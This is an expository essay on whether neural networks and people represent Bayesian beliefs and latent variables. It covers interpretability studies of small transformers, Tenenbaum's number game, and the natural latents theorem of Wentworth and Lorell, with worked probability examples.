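The transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols also worked on longer ones. Its error rose to 0.029 bits at 50 symbols, with no sudden jump after the 20th. This suggests that it had learned a general procedure rather than a separate answer for each position. A version without attention in its top two layers did well at 20 symbols, but its error at 50 was 1.79 bits.

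The first layer of the transformer that learned the codes gave the symbols nearly independent directions. In later layers, attention narrowed to the partners that were still possible, which resembles ruling out hypotheses one by one.

The comparison between designs is less certain than the results for the best transformers. Two transformers of almost the same size had errors of 0.049 and 0.000075 bits on the hidden states, about a 650-fold difference, apparently because the researchers had tuned the more accurate one for the task. An LSTM might also improve with more tuning, and the researchers limit their conclusions about it to the training they used.

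### Storing separate things separately

A belief about many things at once can take a huge amount of space to represent. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested how transformers deal with this. They ran five hidden processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token from a vocabulary of 432. Nothing in the data marked the tokens as having five parts.

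Representing a belief about one process takes two numbers, so ten are enough for all five if the processes are independent. Representing a belief about every combination of their states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

The transformer learned the compact representation. Eleven dimensions held 95% of the variation in its activations, whereas the full representation would have needed 135. Each process also had its own region of the activations, nearly at right angles to the others, so changing the belief about one process would barely affect the beliefs about the others. Larger networks, which had more than enough room for the full representation, gave similar results.

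The researchers then made the compact version inaccurate by replacing some tokens with random ones. To see why this matters, suppose there are two hidden switches, each equally likely to be on or off. A message reports both settings, but half of all messages are random. If the message says that both switches are on, Bayes' rule gives:

- a probability of 62.5% that both are on
- a probability of 75% that each one is on

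An observer who stored only the two 75% figures and treated the switches as independent would calculate the chance that both are on as 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. The correct figure is higher because a message that is right about one switch is probably genuine, and so right about the other.

Even with this noise, the transformers first settled on about ten dimensions, within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten when the noise was low, but when it was high they gradually used more dimensions and made better predictions. So at least for a time, these networks approximated the correct belief by treating related things as independent, as statisticians often do deliberately to save effort.

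Recurrent networks gave partly similar results. The researchers could read beliefs about all five processes even from LSTMs. The processes change over time, so this suggests LSTMs can carry beliefs forward when the rules stay the same throughout training, although they failed when every sequence had new rules.

### A hidden common cause, step by step

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) give the most complete account of how a network does such a calculation. They trained 45 transformers, each with only 4,051 adjustable numbers (parameters), compared with billions in today's large language models.

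The data consisted of groups of three symbols. One symbol stood for a cause, which was equally likely to be plus or minus, and the other two were clues to it. Each clue matched the cause 70% of the time in one context, 80% in another and 90% in a third, and each context had its own symbols. The symbols came in random order, so the network sometimes had to predict the cause from one clue and sometimes from both.

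Suppose the clues are 80% reliable and both indicate plus. Each clue multiplies the odds of plus by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the prior odds are even, the posterior odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. Each clue adds log 4 = 1.39 to the log odds, for a total of 2.77. If the clues disagree, they cancel and the probability stays at 50%.

For each network, the researchers picked one context in which they trained it to predict the cause after a single clue but never after both. To get the held-out cases right, the network had to combine what it had learned about single clues in that context with what it had learned about pairs of clues in the others. Its predictions were less accurate on these cases than on the rest, but still far better than a random baseline.

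By examining the activations, the researchers worked out how the networks did it:

1. The network turns each symbol into a list of 16 numbers. The largest part of the list encodes the symbol's role, meaning whether it is the cause or one of the two clues. A smaller part encodes plus or minus.
2. Attention roughly averages the lists for the symbols seen so far. If two clues agree, the part for plus or minus stays the same. If they disagree, it cancels out. This part is the belief direction. It shows which way the evidence points, but not whether there were one or two clues.
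3. A final normalization step rescales the list to a standard size. The list is shorter after two clues than after one, because the parts that encode different roles partly cancel. Rescaling therefore enlarges the belief, and the network becomes more confident.

A simplified calculation shows why this comes close to Bayes' rule. The role parts of the three symbols add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half the third. If all three have the same length, the role part after two clues is half as long as it was after one. Since the role part makes up most of the list, the whole list is also about half as long, and rescaling it nearly doubles the belief. Bayes' rule doubles the log-odds when a second clue agrees with the first.

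In the held-out cases, the lists shrank less than they should have, so the networks were underconfident. For example, if the second clue had multiplied the log-odds by 1.5 instead of 2, the odds in the 80% context would have been 8 to 1, or 89%.

Mohammadpour and Franke then changed the belief direction directly and measured two predictions. With clues that are 80% reliable, a reasoner who has seen one clue gives the cause an 80% chance of matching it and the other clue a 68% chance. If the probability for the cause rises to 94%, the probability for the other clue should rise to 76%. In the networks, this single internal change moved both predictions together roughly as Bayes' rule requires, which is much stronger evidence than a probe alone provides.

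The researchers call the mechanism genuine Bayesian inference for this task, which seems fair, since it combines the evidence in nearly the right way and for a reason we can follow. But it depends on having exactly two clues. If there were five clues and the role parts were arranged just as evenly, the same mechanism would multiply the log-odds by only about 1.6 when the second clue agreed with the first, and other parts of the network would have to make up the difference. The experiment also can't show whether the networks have a separate prior, because the cause was always equally likely to be plus or minus.

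### Closer to ordinary language

Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, put a known hidden variable into realistic text. A language model wrote ordinary prose while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions. The directions formed a ring, and about every 20 tokens the nudge moved to a neighbouring one. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

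A probe of the new transformer identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, where guessing would give 12.5%. An ideal observer who knew the original model and the rules of the ring would be right 76.2% of the time. A second transformer, trained on text in which the nudge could jump to any of the other directions, scored about 52% on the same documents. So most of the first transformer's success didn't depend on having learned the ring's rules. Its advantage over the second probably did, because that advantage disappeared before the first move in each document, where the rules don't help.

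Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model with ordinary training. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its forecast for the next one closely matched the true curve. Its activations lay on smooth, curved surfaces, and their position on those surfaces depended on the bell curve's mean and spread.

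After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, the researchers switched to a mean of 700. The model's forecast soon centred on the new mean, but it stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. A Bayesian who was certain that the curve never changed would have adapted far more slowly, because the overall average would be only about 336 after 100 of the new numbers. The model behaved more like a reasoner who allows for sudden changes.

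The researchers call these internal states beliefs about the mean and spread, but the results mainly concern the model's predictive distribution. A system could forecast from a running mean and spread of recent numbers without representing how uncertain it is about the true mean.

The curved surfaces also matter for interventions. To shift a forecast centred on 300 to one centred on 500, the researchers moved the activations in a straight line towards those for 700. The forecast reached 500 but became much too wide. Following the curve kept the width closer to what it should have been. So when a simple intervention fails, the network may still use the belief, and the researchers may have changed it in the wrong way.

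### Training a language model on Bayesian advice

Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained existing language models to imitate a Bayesian assistant. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a user over five rounds. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The assistant doesn't know how much the user cares about each of these, but after every round it sees which flight the user prefers. The Bayesian assistant updates its beliefs about the user's preferences after each choice and recommends the flight with the highest expected utility.

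The team fine-tuned one copy of a model on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, and another copy on the user's true choices. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, then examined both copies, mainly using Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters. They set four requirements for a Bayesian decision maker:

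| Requirement | Measure | Trained on Bayesian advice | Trained on true choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It acts like a Bayesian | Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 84% | 69% |
| It represents the right beliefs | Divergence of the decoded posterior from the correct one (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| It acts on those beliefs | Balanced accuracy after researchers insert a different belief | 77% | 52% |
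| It turns beliefs into choices correctly | Improvement when an exact calculation replaces the model's own choice | 2 points | 9 points |

The 84% and 69% measure agreement with the Bayesian assistant, not how often the models picked the user's favourite flight, so the comparison favours the copy that learned to imitate the assistant. That copy's disagreements with the assistant are more telling. In those cases, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and only 17% to the assistant's last choice. Changing the order of the earlier rounds also made no significant difference, as expected for a Bayesian.

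Probes could recover the prior, the posterior and the size of the latest update from the model's middle layers. The model developed these representations from training data that contained recommended flights but not the probabilities behind them.

To test whether the model used them, Tsvilodub and colleagues mixed in activations typical of a user with a strong preference, such as a dislike of high prices. They then checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it shouldn't. The model passed this test 77% of the time, with both kinds of case weighted equally. A random change of the same size had almost no effect. But the researchers had to alter eight layers and 33 tokens at once, because changing a single place did nothing. In the upper layers, probes could still read the belief, but altering it no longer changed the recommendation.

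To test the fourth requirement, the researchers fed the decoded beliefs into an exact expected utility calculation. For the copy trained on Bayesian advice, the calculation's recommendations were barely better than the copy's own. Its remaining errors therefore seem to come mostly from inaccurate beliefs, although the probes may also have decoded those beliefs imperfectly. The copy trained on true choices had useful information that it didn't fully use.

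How the model forms its beliefs is less clear. It might update them after each round, as the Bayesian assistant does, or gather all the evidence at the end. The researchers blocked parts of the model's attention so that it could only do one or the other. Its agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56% when it could only update round by round, and to 68% when it could only gather the evidence at the end. The model seems closer to gathering the evidence at the end, but neither description fits it well.

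### What this means for the three claims

Many small networks behave as Bayesian reasoners would on the kinds of problem they were trained on. This match is more informative than most matches between Bayesian models and people's behaviour, because the researchers fixed the prior and likelihood in advance. We would also expect it from successful training on log loss.

The evidence for the representational claim varies more. The common-cause networks support it well, since the researchers could read the belief, alter it, and see two predictions change correctly. The flight model partly supports it. For belief-state geometry and the separate storage of hidden processes, the main evidence comes from reading the activations, which doesn't show how the networks use them.

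The common-cause networks best support the process claim, because we can follow how they combine the evidence into a posterior. They do it by averaging and normalizing, which gives almost the same answer as multiplying a list of probabilities and rescaling the results, the method used in the grid of coin biases. For the flight model, nobody has yet found the steps that produce the posterior.

Large pretrained models may not work in the same way. Most hidden variables in ordinary text affect a large model's predictions only slightly, and training does little to correct errors that barely increase the loss, so the model's beliefs about these variables may stay inaccurate. Real text also has far more possible hidden states than a model has dimensions, as Shai and colleagues point out. A large model must therefore compress its beliefs, perhaps by storing them separately as the small transformers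 did, which could also make them inaccurate.

Bayesian behaviour can also depend on the task. Llama inferred a bell curve from a list of numbers without special training. But before fine-tuning, Gemma scored close to chance on the flight task, and probes found almost none of the relevant beliefs in it. The fine-tuned copy shows that a language model can learn to hold and use such beliefs, but not that language models form them by default. Both models are much smaller than the strongest current ones, which might do better on the flight task without special training.

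## Treating concepts as unobserved variables in a probabilistic model

Cognitive scientists modelled concepts as unobserved variables long before researchers looked for beliefs inside transformers. A common teaching example is the number game, which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used to study how people learn a concept from a few examples.

### The number game

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999), asked people to imagine a computer program that accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. They saw one or more numbers picked at random from those the program accepts, and rated how likely it was to accept others. The concept, the full set of accepted numbers, is a latent variable because people see only examples from it.

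Tenenbaum's model starts with 5,083 possible concepts. Some are mathematical, such as even numbers, primes and multiples of 7. The rest are ranges, such as 16 to 23. If a concept contains k numbers, each of them has a 1/k chance of being picked, so n examples that all fit the concept have a likelihood of (1/k)ⁿ. If any example doesn't fit, the likelihood is zero.

Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. There are 6 powers of two up to 100 (starting from 2) and 50 even numbers, so the likelihood ratio is:

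(1/6)⁴ ÷ (1/50)⁴ = (50/6)⁴ ≈ 4,800

The model gives these two concepts the same prior, but after four examples "powers of two" is about 4,800 times as probable as "even numbers", because four random picks from the even numbers would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. After 16 alone, the ratio is only about 8. Tenenbaum calls this preference for smaller concepts the size principle.

To compute the probability that a new number belongs to the concept, the model adds up the posterior probabilities of all the concepts that contain that number. After 16 alone, many concepts are still plausible, so many numbers get a moderate probability. After all four examples, 32 is almost certain to belong and 18 almost certain not to. If the examples are instead 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple rule fits, so the posterior spreads over many overlapping ranges, and the probability falls off gradually below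 16 and above 23.

Eight people's ratings showed all three patterns. The model accounted for 91% of the variation in their average ratings, compared with 74% for a version that ignored the size of concepts and 47% for one that always chose the smallest concept that fitted.

Tenenbaum found the same effect when people learned made-up nouns from pictures. People who saw one example of a "blicket" were unsure how widely the word applied, but those who saw three, all dalmatians, mostly restricted it to dalmatians.

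### How well such models fit

The model's success depends heavily on which concepts are on its list. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 also fit "powers of two except 4 and 32", which has only four members. Its likelihood is (6/4)⁴ times that of "powers of two", or about five times as high. This concept isn't on the list because Tenenbaum included only psychologically plausible ones. That choice is sensible, but it means the list provides much of the explanation. In *Exhuming similarity*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2002) objected to a related paper by Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, arguing that studying how comparing things suggests hypotheses would be more fruitful.

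The model also does less well on a larger dataset. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, used yes-or-no answers from an experiment with 255 sets of examples. On 51 sets kept aside for testing, the correlation between the model's predictions and the proportion of people who said yes was 0.66, which means the predictions accounted for about 44% of the variation in that proportion. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Tenenbaum designed his sets to bring out particular patterns.

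After the examples 66 and 78, the model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 53% and "even numbers" only 5%, but people mostly overlooked the multiples of 6 or found them less compelling. After 8, 80 and 48, people's answers partly fitted "numbers ending in 8", which the model rules out because 80 doesn't end in 8. When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior for every concept, the correlation rose only to 0.67. It rose to 0.78 when they let the likelihoods vary freely as well. So a different prior doesn't seem to be the main reason people depart from the model.

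Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, had AI agents search for better models of the 272,700 answers from the same experiment. The model that best predicted answers the search had not used was still Bayesian, but it treated each example as weaker evidence than an ideal reasoner would. If each example counted for half as much, the ratio of 4,800 to 1 would fall to about 69 to 1. This underweighting resembles the conservatism Edwards found with poker chips. But the search started from three Bayesian models, so it is not surprising that it ended with another.

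Results for logical concepts, such as "blue or a circle", are also mixed. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, found that a Bayesian model agreed well with both individual and average judgements. But Lake and his co-authors point out that in a later study of 108 such concepts, the best Bayesian model treated about half of the labels on objects as random noise.

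### Trees and balls

Wentworth and Lorell apply the same idea to everyday concepts. Things with bark also tend to have leaves, wood and roots. If a child asks why, an adult might answer "because they're trees". In a probabilistic model, "tree" is a latent variable that explains why these features go together.

For example, suppose 20% of the tall objects in a town are trees. A tree has a 95% chance of having bark and, independently, a 95% chance of having roots. For any other tall object, both chances are 5%. Then 23% of all the tall objects have roots, but 79% of those with bark do. Once we know that an object is a tree, the chance of roots is 95% whether or not we have noticed any bark, because the variable (whether the object is a tree) accounts for the whole correlation between bark and roots.

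Such a variable also saves memory. A table covering every combination of 30 yes-or-no features has about a billion entries. If "tree" explains all the connections between the features, an agent needs only 61 numbers: one for the proportion of objects that are trees, 30 for the chance of each feature in trees, and 30 for the chance of each feature in everything else.

"Ball" works the same way. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* describes the general concept as a collection of approximate facts, such as that balls are roughly spherical, fly through the air as a unit, and usually bounce or roll when they land. Someone who sees a new round object can infer that it is a ball and expect it to have the other properties.

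In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that the way children learn words supports this view. If objects differ in 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible kinds of object. A child who thought a word might cover any set of these kinds would need about a million labelled examples to be sure of its meaning. Real images contain far more information than 20 features, yet children often learn a word from a handful of examples. So they must already have a short list of candidate meanings, which Wentworth and Lorell think are latent variables in the child's model of the world. The argument shows that children strongly favour some meanings over others, but a general preference for simple rules might explain this without the child having a latent variable for each candidate.

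They also ran a standard clustering program twice, from different starting points, to group about 150 iris flowers by their measurements without using species labels. The uncertainty about a flower's group was about 1.57 bits in each run, but knowing its group in one run reduced the uncertainty in the other to 0.22 bits. This shows that a learner can find much the same latent variable from different starting points. It is weaker evidence about different minds, because both runs used the same program and the same four measurements.

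### A world model built like a program

Wentworth and Lorell imagine a Bayesian agent whose world model resembles a computer program with reusable parts. One small model of how a ball moves can serve for every ball, and because a part can call itself, a few lines of code can describe an endless chain of causes. Many people instead imagine a Bayesian agent that lists every possible state of the world and assigns each a probability, which Wentworth and Lorell think makes real minds seem less Bayesian than they are.

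*Concepts in a probabilistic language of thought* takes a similar view of concepts. In *Language Is Not All You Need*, Tenenbaum (2026) still defends such programs as a way to understand intelligence.

When this agent learns something, it updates the variables directly connected to the news, then their neighbours, and so on, which is called message-passing. Suppose a chain of yes-or-no variables each start at 50%, and each matches the one before it 80% of the time. If the agent learns that the first is true, the second rises to 80%, the third to 68% and the fourth to about 61%. The eleventh rises by only 0.3 percentage points, so the agent could stop updating well before then and lose little accuracy. Choices can also be local, because an agent choosing between two lunches only has to compare the consequences that differ between them.

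Wentworth and Lorell say that nobody yet knows exactly how message-passing should work in large, complex models. The results on how much computation inference requires suggest that no method will work for all such models, so this account is most plausible where influence fades quickly, as in the chain above.

### Conclusions that go out of date

The agent also stores (or caches) some of its conclusions to save time, which can make its beliefs inconsistent. Suppose a manager believes that a project is on schedule because a colleague reported that it was. Months later, the manager learns that the colleague invents figures. The manager stops trusting the colleague but still says that the project is on schedule when someone asks, because the manager recalls the stored conclusion without rechecking the reason for it.

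Stored conclusions could explain why people fail to see what follows from their own beliefs, and why they contradict themselves about the same subject in different settings. If an agent also stores how useful things are for its goals, it might keep up a habit that no longer serves any of those goals.

*Coherence of Caches and Agents* shows that an agent can often find such errors without checking everything. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. If a program has stored 3, 5 and 11 in a row, we can tell from those three numbers alone that something is wrong. Similarly, the manager would only have to think about the report and the schedule together.

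The post derives a test of behaviour from the same idea. Suppose agents of the same type always swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, and a pizza for a cookie. No ranking of the three foods makes every swap an improvement, so we can tell, without knowing the agents' goal in advance, that it isn't to end up with the best of these foods. But the agents might simply enjoy swapping, and the post accepts that any behaviour can maximize some utility function if the function can depend on the whole course of events. The post also leaves out probability and approximation, so its test doesn't directly apply to beliefs like the manager's.

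For beliefs, the picture predicts little until someone specifies what the agent stores, because a defender could otherwise attribute any mistake to an outdated conclusion. A more definite version would predict that contradictions are most common between beliefs formed at different times, and that they usually disappear when people consider the two beliefs together. The Linda problem goes against the second prediction, because most people made the error even though they compared the two statements directly. Stored conclusions don't explain that error, so the picture would have to be combined with something else, such as the sampling models.

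### Describing information without describing steps

The best argument for modelling concepts with probability is that probability can describe how much information a state carries, and what an agent predicts, without describing how the agent works. The argument therefore doesn't depend on those details.

Suppose a corridor is occupied half the time. A motion-sensor lamp is on 90% of the time when someone is there and 10% of the time when nobody is. Someone who knows these figures and sees the lamp on should be 90% sure that the corridor is occupied. On average, checking the lamp removes about 0.53 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. These results would still hold if an electrician rewired the lamp without changing its error rates, and they don't imply that the lamp has beliefs.

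A single set of probabilities can describe the predictions of two systems that compute them differently. Lake and colleagues trained a transformer to imitate Tenenbaum's model on invented rounds of the number game. On new sets of examples, its predictions correlated with the model's at 0.997. Tenenbaum's model calculates each prediction by summing over thousands of concepts, while the transformer produces one without doing that sum.

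The answers to many questions about concepts depend on how states, features and predictions vary together. For example, we can ask whether "tree" accounts for the connection between bark and roots, or how much we can learn about one person's sorting of objects from another's. If people turned out not to follow Bayes' rule, we could still ask and answer these questions in the same way.

### Whose probabilities they are

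Suppose a researcher says that Ana, who has seen 16, 8, 2 and 64, is 99% sure that the concept is "powers of two". There are three ways to read this:

| Whose probability it is | What the statement means | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's own | Some state of Ana's mind stands for 99% and affects what she does | The representational claim holds for Ana |
| Attributed to Ana from her behaviour | Ana answers as a Bayesian who was 99% sure would | One prior and likelihood fit her answers to many questions, including new ones, better than simpler rules do |
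| The researcher's | Giving "powers of two" a weight of 99% is a good way to summarize her answers | The summary is accurate for the answers it covers |

The lamp is an example of the researcher's reading, because the 90% is the degree of belief of the person looking at it. In another example, Lake and colleagues trained their transformer further on people's answers, then summarized its predictions for 8, 80 and 48 as a mixture of simple concepts, including 26% "multiples of 8", 24% "ending in 8" and 17% "even numbers". They calculated these weights from the transformer's outputs and kept the number of concepts small to make the summary readable. The weights can't be the posterior of a Bayesian who takes the examples at face value, because seeing 80 would lead such a Bayesian to rule out "ending in 8". They still help show how people's answers differ from Tenenbaum's model.

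In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) fitted Tenenbaum's Bayesian model to people and to o1-mini, an older OpenAI model. The best-fitting prior gave mathematical rules 90% of the weight for people and 100% for o1-mini. But the fit for o1-mini was poor, with a divergence of 0.49 compared with 0.30 for people, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). A model with no prior, which simply picks the concept with the highest likelihood, fitted o1-mini better (0.42) and people much worse (0.66). These results give some reason to attribute a prior to people in this task, but little reason to attribute one to o1-mini.

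Newer models also seem to favour rules. *CogGym* (2026) describes a case in which only 18% of people who saw 15, 39 and 35 thought 41 was likely to come next. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 each answered in all ten runs that it was likely, because all the numbers are odd. The size principle gives some support to people's caution. The range from 15 to 39 contains 25 numbers, half as many as the odd numbers up to 100, so three examples favour the range over the odd numbers by 2³, or 8 to 1, before priors. But the researchers picked this case because the disagreement was so large. A model could also answer "yes" every time without being certain, if it does so whenever it assigns 41 a probability above one half.

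Some conclusions require the probabilities, or at least the latent variables, to be the agent's own. Wentworth and Lorell argue that people's values are mostly about latent variables. A parent wants a child to be safe, which is different from wanting to be told so. If "the child is safe" is only a variable in a researcher's model, the researcher can conclude that the parent's state carries information about the child's safety, but not that the parent cares whether the child is safe.

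### The same predictions from different concepts

As we saw with Pólya's urn, even a complete record of an agent's predictions doesn't reveal its latent variables, so we couldn't work out its concepts from that record even if it behaved like a perfect Bayesian. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two agents that make the same predictions about a die. One thinks the die has an unknown bias and starts with a uniform prior over all possible biases. The other has no concept of bias and thinks earlier rolls directly affect later ones. To get the probability of each face on the next roll, it adds 1 to the number of times that face has come up and divides by the number of rolls plus 6.

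Suppose the die lands on 6, then 6, then 3. The second agent gives this sequence a probability of:

1/6 × 2/7 × 1/8 = 1/168

The first agent also gets 1/168, by averaging over all the possible biases. The two agents give the same probability to every other sequence too, and so to any number of sixes in the next thousand rolls. Asking more questions about the rolls therefore won't tell them apart.

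We might extend the test by filing down one corner of the die. The first agent has an obvious way to account for this, because filing could change the bias. But the second might have another rule for how filing affects later rolls. Extending the test gives us more predictions to compare, but different sets of latent variables could still produce all of them.

Everyday concepts have the same problem. One person might have a general concept of trees, while another has only separate concepts of conifers and broadleaved trees, yet they could have exactly the same expectations about every plant they meet. We couldn't work out from their predictions what either of them meant by a promise to protect trees.

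To distinguish such agents, we have to look inside them. If an agent has a variable for "tree", some internal state should respond to bark, leaves and roots. When the agent can see only bark, changing this state should change its expectations about leaves and roots together, by about the right amounts. The change should also affect expectations that researchers didn't use to find the state, such as whether the object will grow. In an agent with only direct associations, researchers could weaken the link from bark to roots without affecting the link from bark to leaves. The small common-cause networks passed a test of this kind when one internal change moved two predictions together.

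This test is less decisive for the die, because changing the second agent's count of sixes would alter all its later forecasts together, just as changing a belief about the bias would. We might learn more from a test of immediate transfer, such as telling both agents that the die came from a box in which half the dice always land on 6. Like the device with two counters, an agent with only counts and a fixed rule couldn't use this information.

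Wentworth and Lorell hope that theory will help with this search. They think researchers who study the inside of neural networks don't know precisely what a human concept is, so they can't tell when they have found its counterpart in a network. A mathematical account of what words like "teacup" refer to would give these researchers something definite to look for. Wentworth and Lorell call their own attempts at such an account toy models.

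### Where probabilistic models of concepts can mislead

A model can only reveal concepts that its maker has thought of. Lake and colleagues warn that their summaries use only the concepts in the original Bayesian model, so the summaries may miss new concepts that people or networks use. A summary can fit quite well even if none of its parts corresponds to anything in the agent.

Assuming that an agent has a single distribution can also be a mistake. Gemini's forecasts changed with the wording of the question and often conflicted across separate conversations. An average of such answers may describe them well as a group but fail to predict what the model will do in any one conversation.

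A model that describes an agent's predictions may also be a poor guide to the agent's mistakes. If we assume the manager updates every belief at once, we will expect the news about the colleague to change the manager's plans for the project. If we knew which conclusions the manager had stored, we would expect the plans to stay the same until something reminded the manager of the report.

Latent variables suit the environment in which an agent learned them. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* points out that if the environment changes, the agent needs new latent variables to summarize what it observes. Language models have learned mostly from text that people wrote, and much less from direct contact with the physical world. A language model's concept of a tree might therefore summarize very well what people write about trees, but be less reliable for predicting which way a particular tree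 will fall.

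## A theorem on concepts that different agents share, and what it assumes about them

Two agents can make exactly the same predictions using different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when one agent's latent must contain all the information in the other's.

### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns something with at least two observable parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent can have two useful properties:

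- It mediates between the parts if they are independent given the latent. Once we know the latent, seeing one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- It is redundant if each part alone is enough to determine it.

A natural latent is both redundant and a mediator. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. The temperature is very nearly redundant because we can measure it precisely from any region that holds a great many molecules. It also very nearly mediates between regions that aren't too close together, because the chaotic motion of the molecules destroys any other connection between them.

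The colour of a bike in a photograph is redundant, since any small patch of the bike reveals it. But the colour may not mediate between patches, because they also share the lighting.

### An exact example

Suppose we toss three fair coins, A, B and C. We write the results of A and C on one card and the results of B and C on another. The first card is X₁ and the second is X₂. Some possible latents are:

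| Latent | Does it mediate? | Does X₁ determine it? | Does X₂ determine it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, B and C | Yes | No | No |
| A | No | Yes | No |
| A constant, which carries no information | No | Yes | Yes |

Only C is a natural latent. Suppose Alice's only latent is C, while Bob's is the pair A and C. They make the same predictions about the cards, and both latents mediate. Bob can work out Alice's latent by ignoring A, but Alice can't work out Bob's because C carries no information about A.

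### Why the theorem holds

Suppose Alice's latent L is redundant and Bob's latent M mediates.

1. Either part determines L, so L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Given M, the two parts are independent. So f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too, because each depends on only one part.
3. But both of these are L, so L is independent of itself given M. If L has some value with probability p, then p = p × p, because "L has this value, and L has this value" is the same event as "L has this value". So p is either 0 or 1.
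4. Once we know M, therefore, L has only one possible value, which means that M determines L.

If both latents are natural, each determines the other, so they contain the same information.

For example, suppose two people make the same predictions about plants, but one has a general concept of trees and the other has only separate concepts of conifers and broadleaved trees. Suppose also that the bark alone or the roots alone would reveal whether a plant is a tree. The second person's variable has three values (conifer, broadleaved and neither), and it mediates between bark and roots. The theorem then implies that this variable determines whether a plant is a tree, which the second person can work out by merging the first two values. The theorem doesn't imply that the first person can tell conifers from broadleaved trees.

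Redundancy is also necessary if Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediator Bob might use. Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent, which mediates trivially because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁. Bob might also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. A commenter on the online version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper adds that we have to assume that Alice's latent mediates. Otherwise it could be a constant, which Bob can always work out but which is useless as a concept.

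This is a guarantee against the worst case. Two people with similar brains and upbringings may share many concepts that aren't natural latents.

### When the conditions hold only approximately

Few real latents meet both conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. The mediation error is the dependence that remains between the parts once we know the latent. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after we see only one part. *Natural Latents* proves its approximate theorem with diagrams, and *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short algebraic proof. For two parts, the result is:

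H(L | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(L | X₁) + H(L | X₂)

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent once we know Bob's. The right side has the mediation error of Bob's latent and, for each part, a redundancy error of Alice's latent.

For example, suppose Carol starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, tosses the coin 1,000 times, notes whether most tosses landed heads, and then does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority unless the coin is almost fair. On average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain after she sees only the second batch. Counting this error once for each batch gives the theorem's bound, which is that at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first majority remain given the bias. But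 the first batch determines its own majority exactly and so adds no error, which lowers the bound to 0.058 bits, compared with about 1 bit of uncertainty at the start.

The theorem also applies to an agent with no concept of bias, such as the one that thinks earlier rolls of a die directly affect later ones. That agent's tally of the first batch of rolls mediates between the two batches, because it contains everything the agent uses to predict the second. The tally must therefore roughly determine anything the agent could learn from either batch alone, such as whether the die strongly favours sixes. So the other agent's remark that "this die is biased towards six" has a translation in terms of the tally.

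### How noise limits natural latents

Even a little noise can destroy an exact natural latent. Suppose that, 1% of the time, we replace the C on the second card with the result of a fresh toss. The cards still share 0.955 bits of information, but every combination of cards is now possible, so no informative fact about one card is certain to match a fact about the other. In 1973 Peter Gács and János Körner studied how much two observers can each compute from their own observations while being certain of getting the same answer. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) connects their work to natural latents.

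Two variables can be highly correlated and have nothing explicitly in common, as *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) points out. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) states that the common part of two variables accounts for all the information they share exactly when it mediates between them. A common part that mediates in this way is a natural latent.

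The noisy cards still have a good approximate natural latent. The original C mediates exactly between the cards, and someone who sees only the second card has 0.045 bits of uncertainty about C.

Precise quantities are harder to share than coarse ones. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a long run of tosses of the same coin. The bias mediates between the runs, but adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026) shows that this gives her about half a bit more information about the bias, however long the runs are. It also shows the same limit for two nearly identical measurements with bell-curve noise. If we let the latent leave some of the correlation unexplained, we can reduce the larger of the two errors to about a fifth of a bit, but no further. These errors may not matter much in practice, since half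 a bit means that Alice's error bars are about 1.4 times as wide as they would be with both runs.

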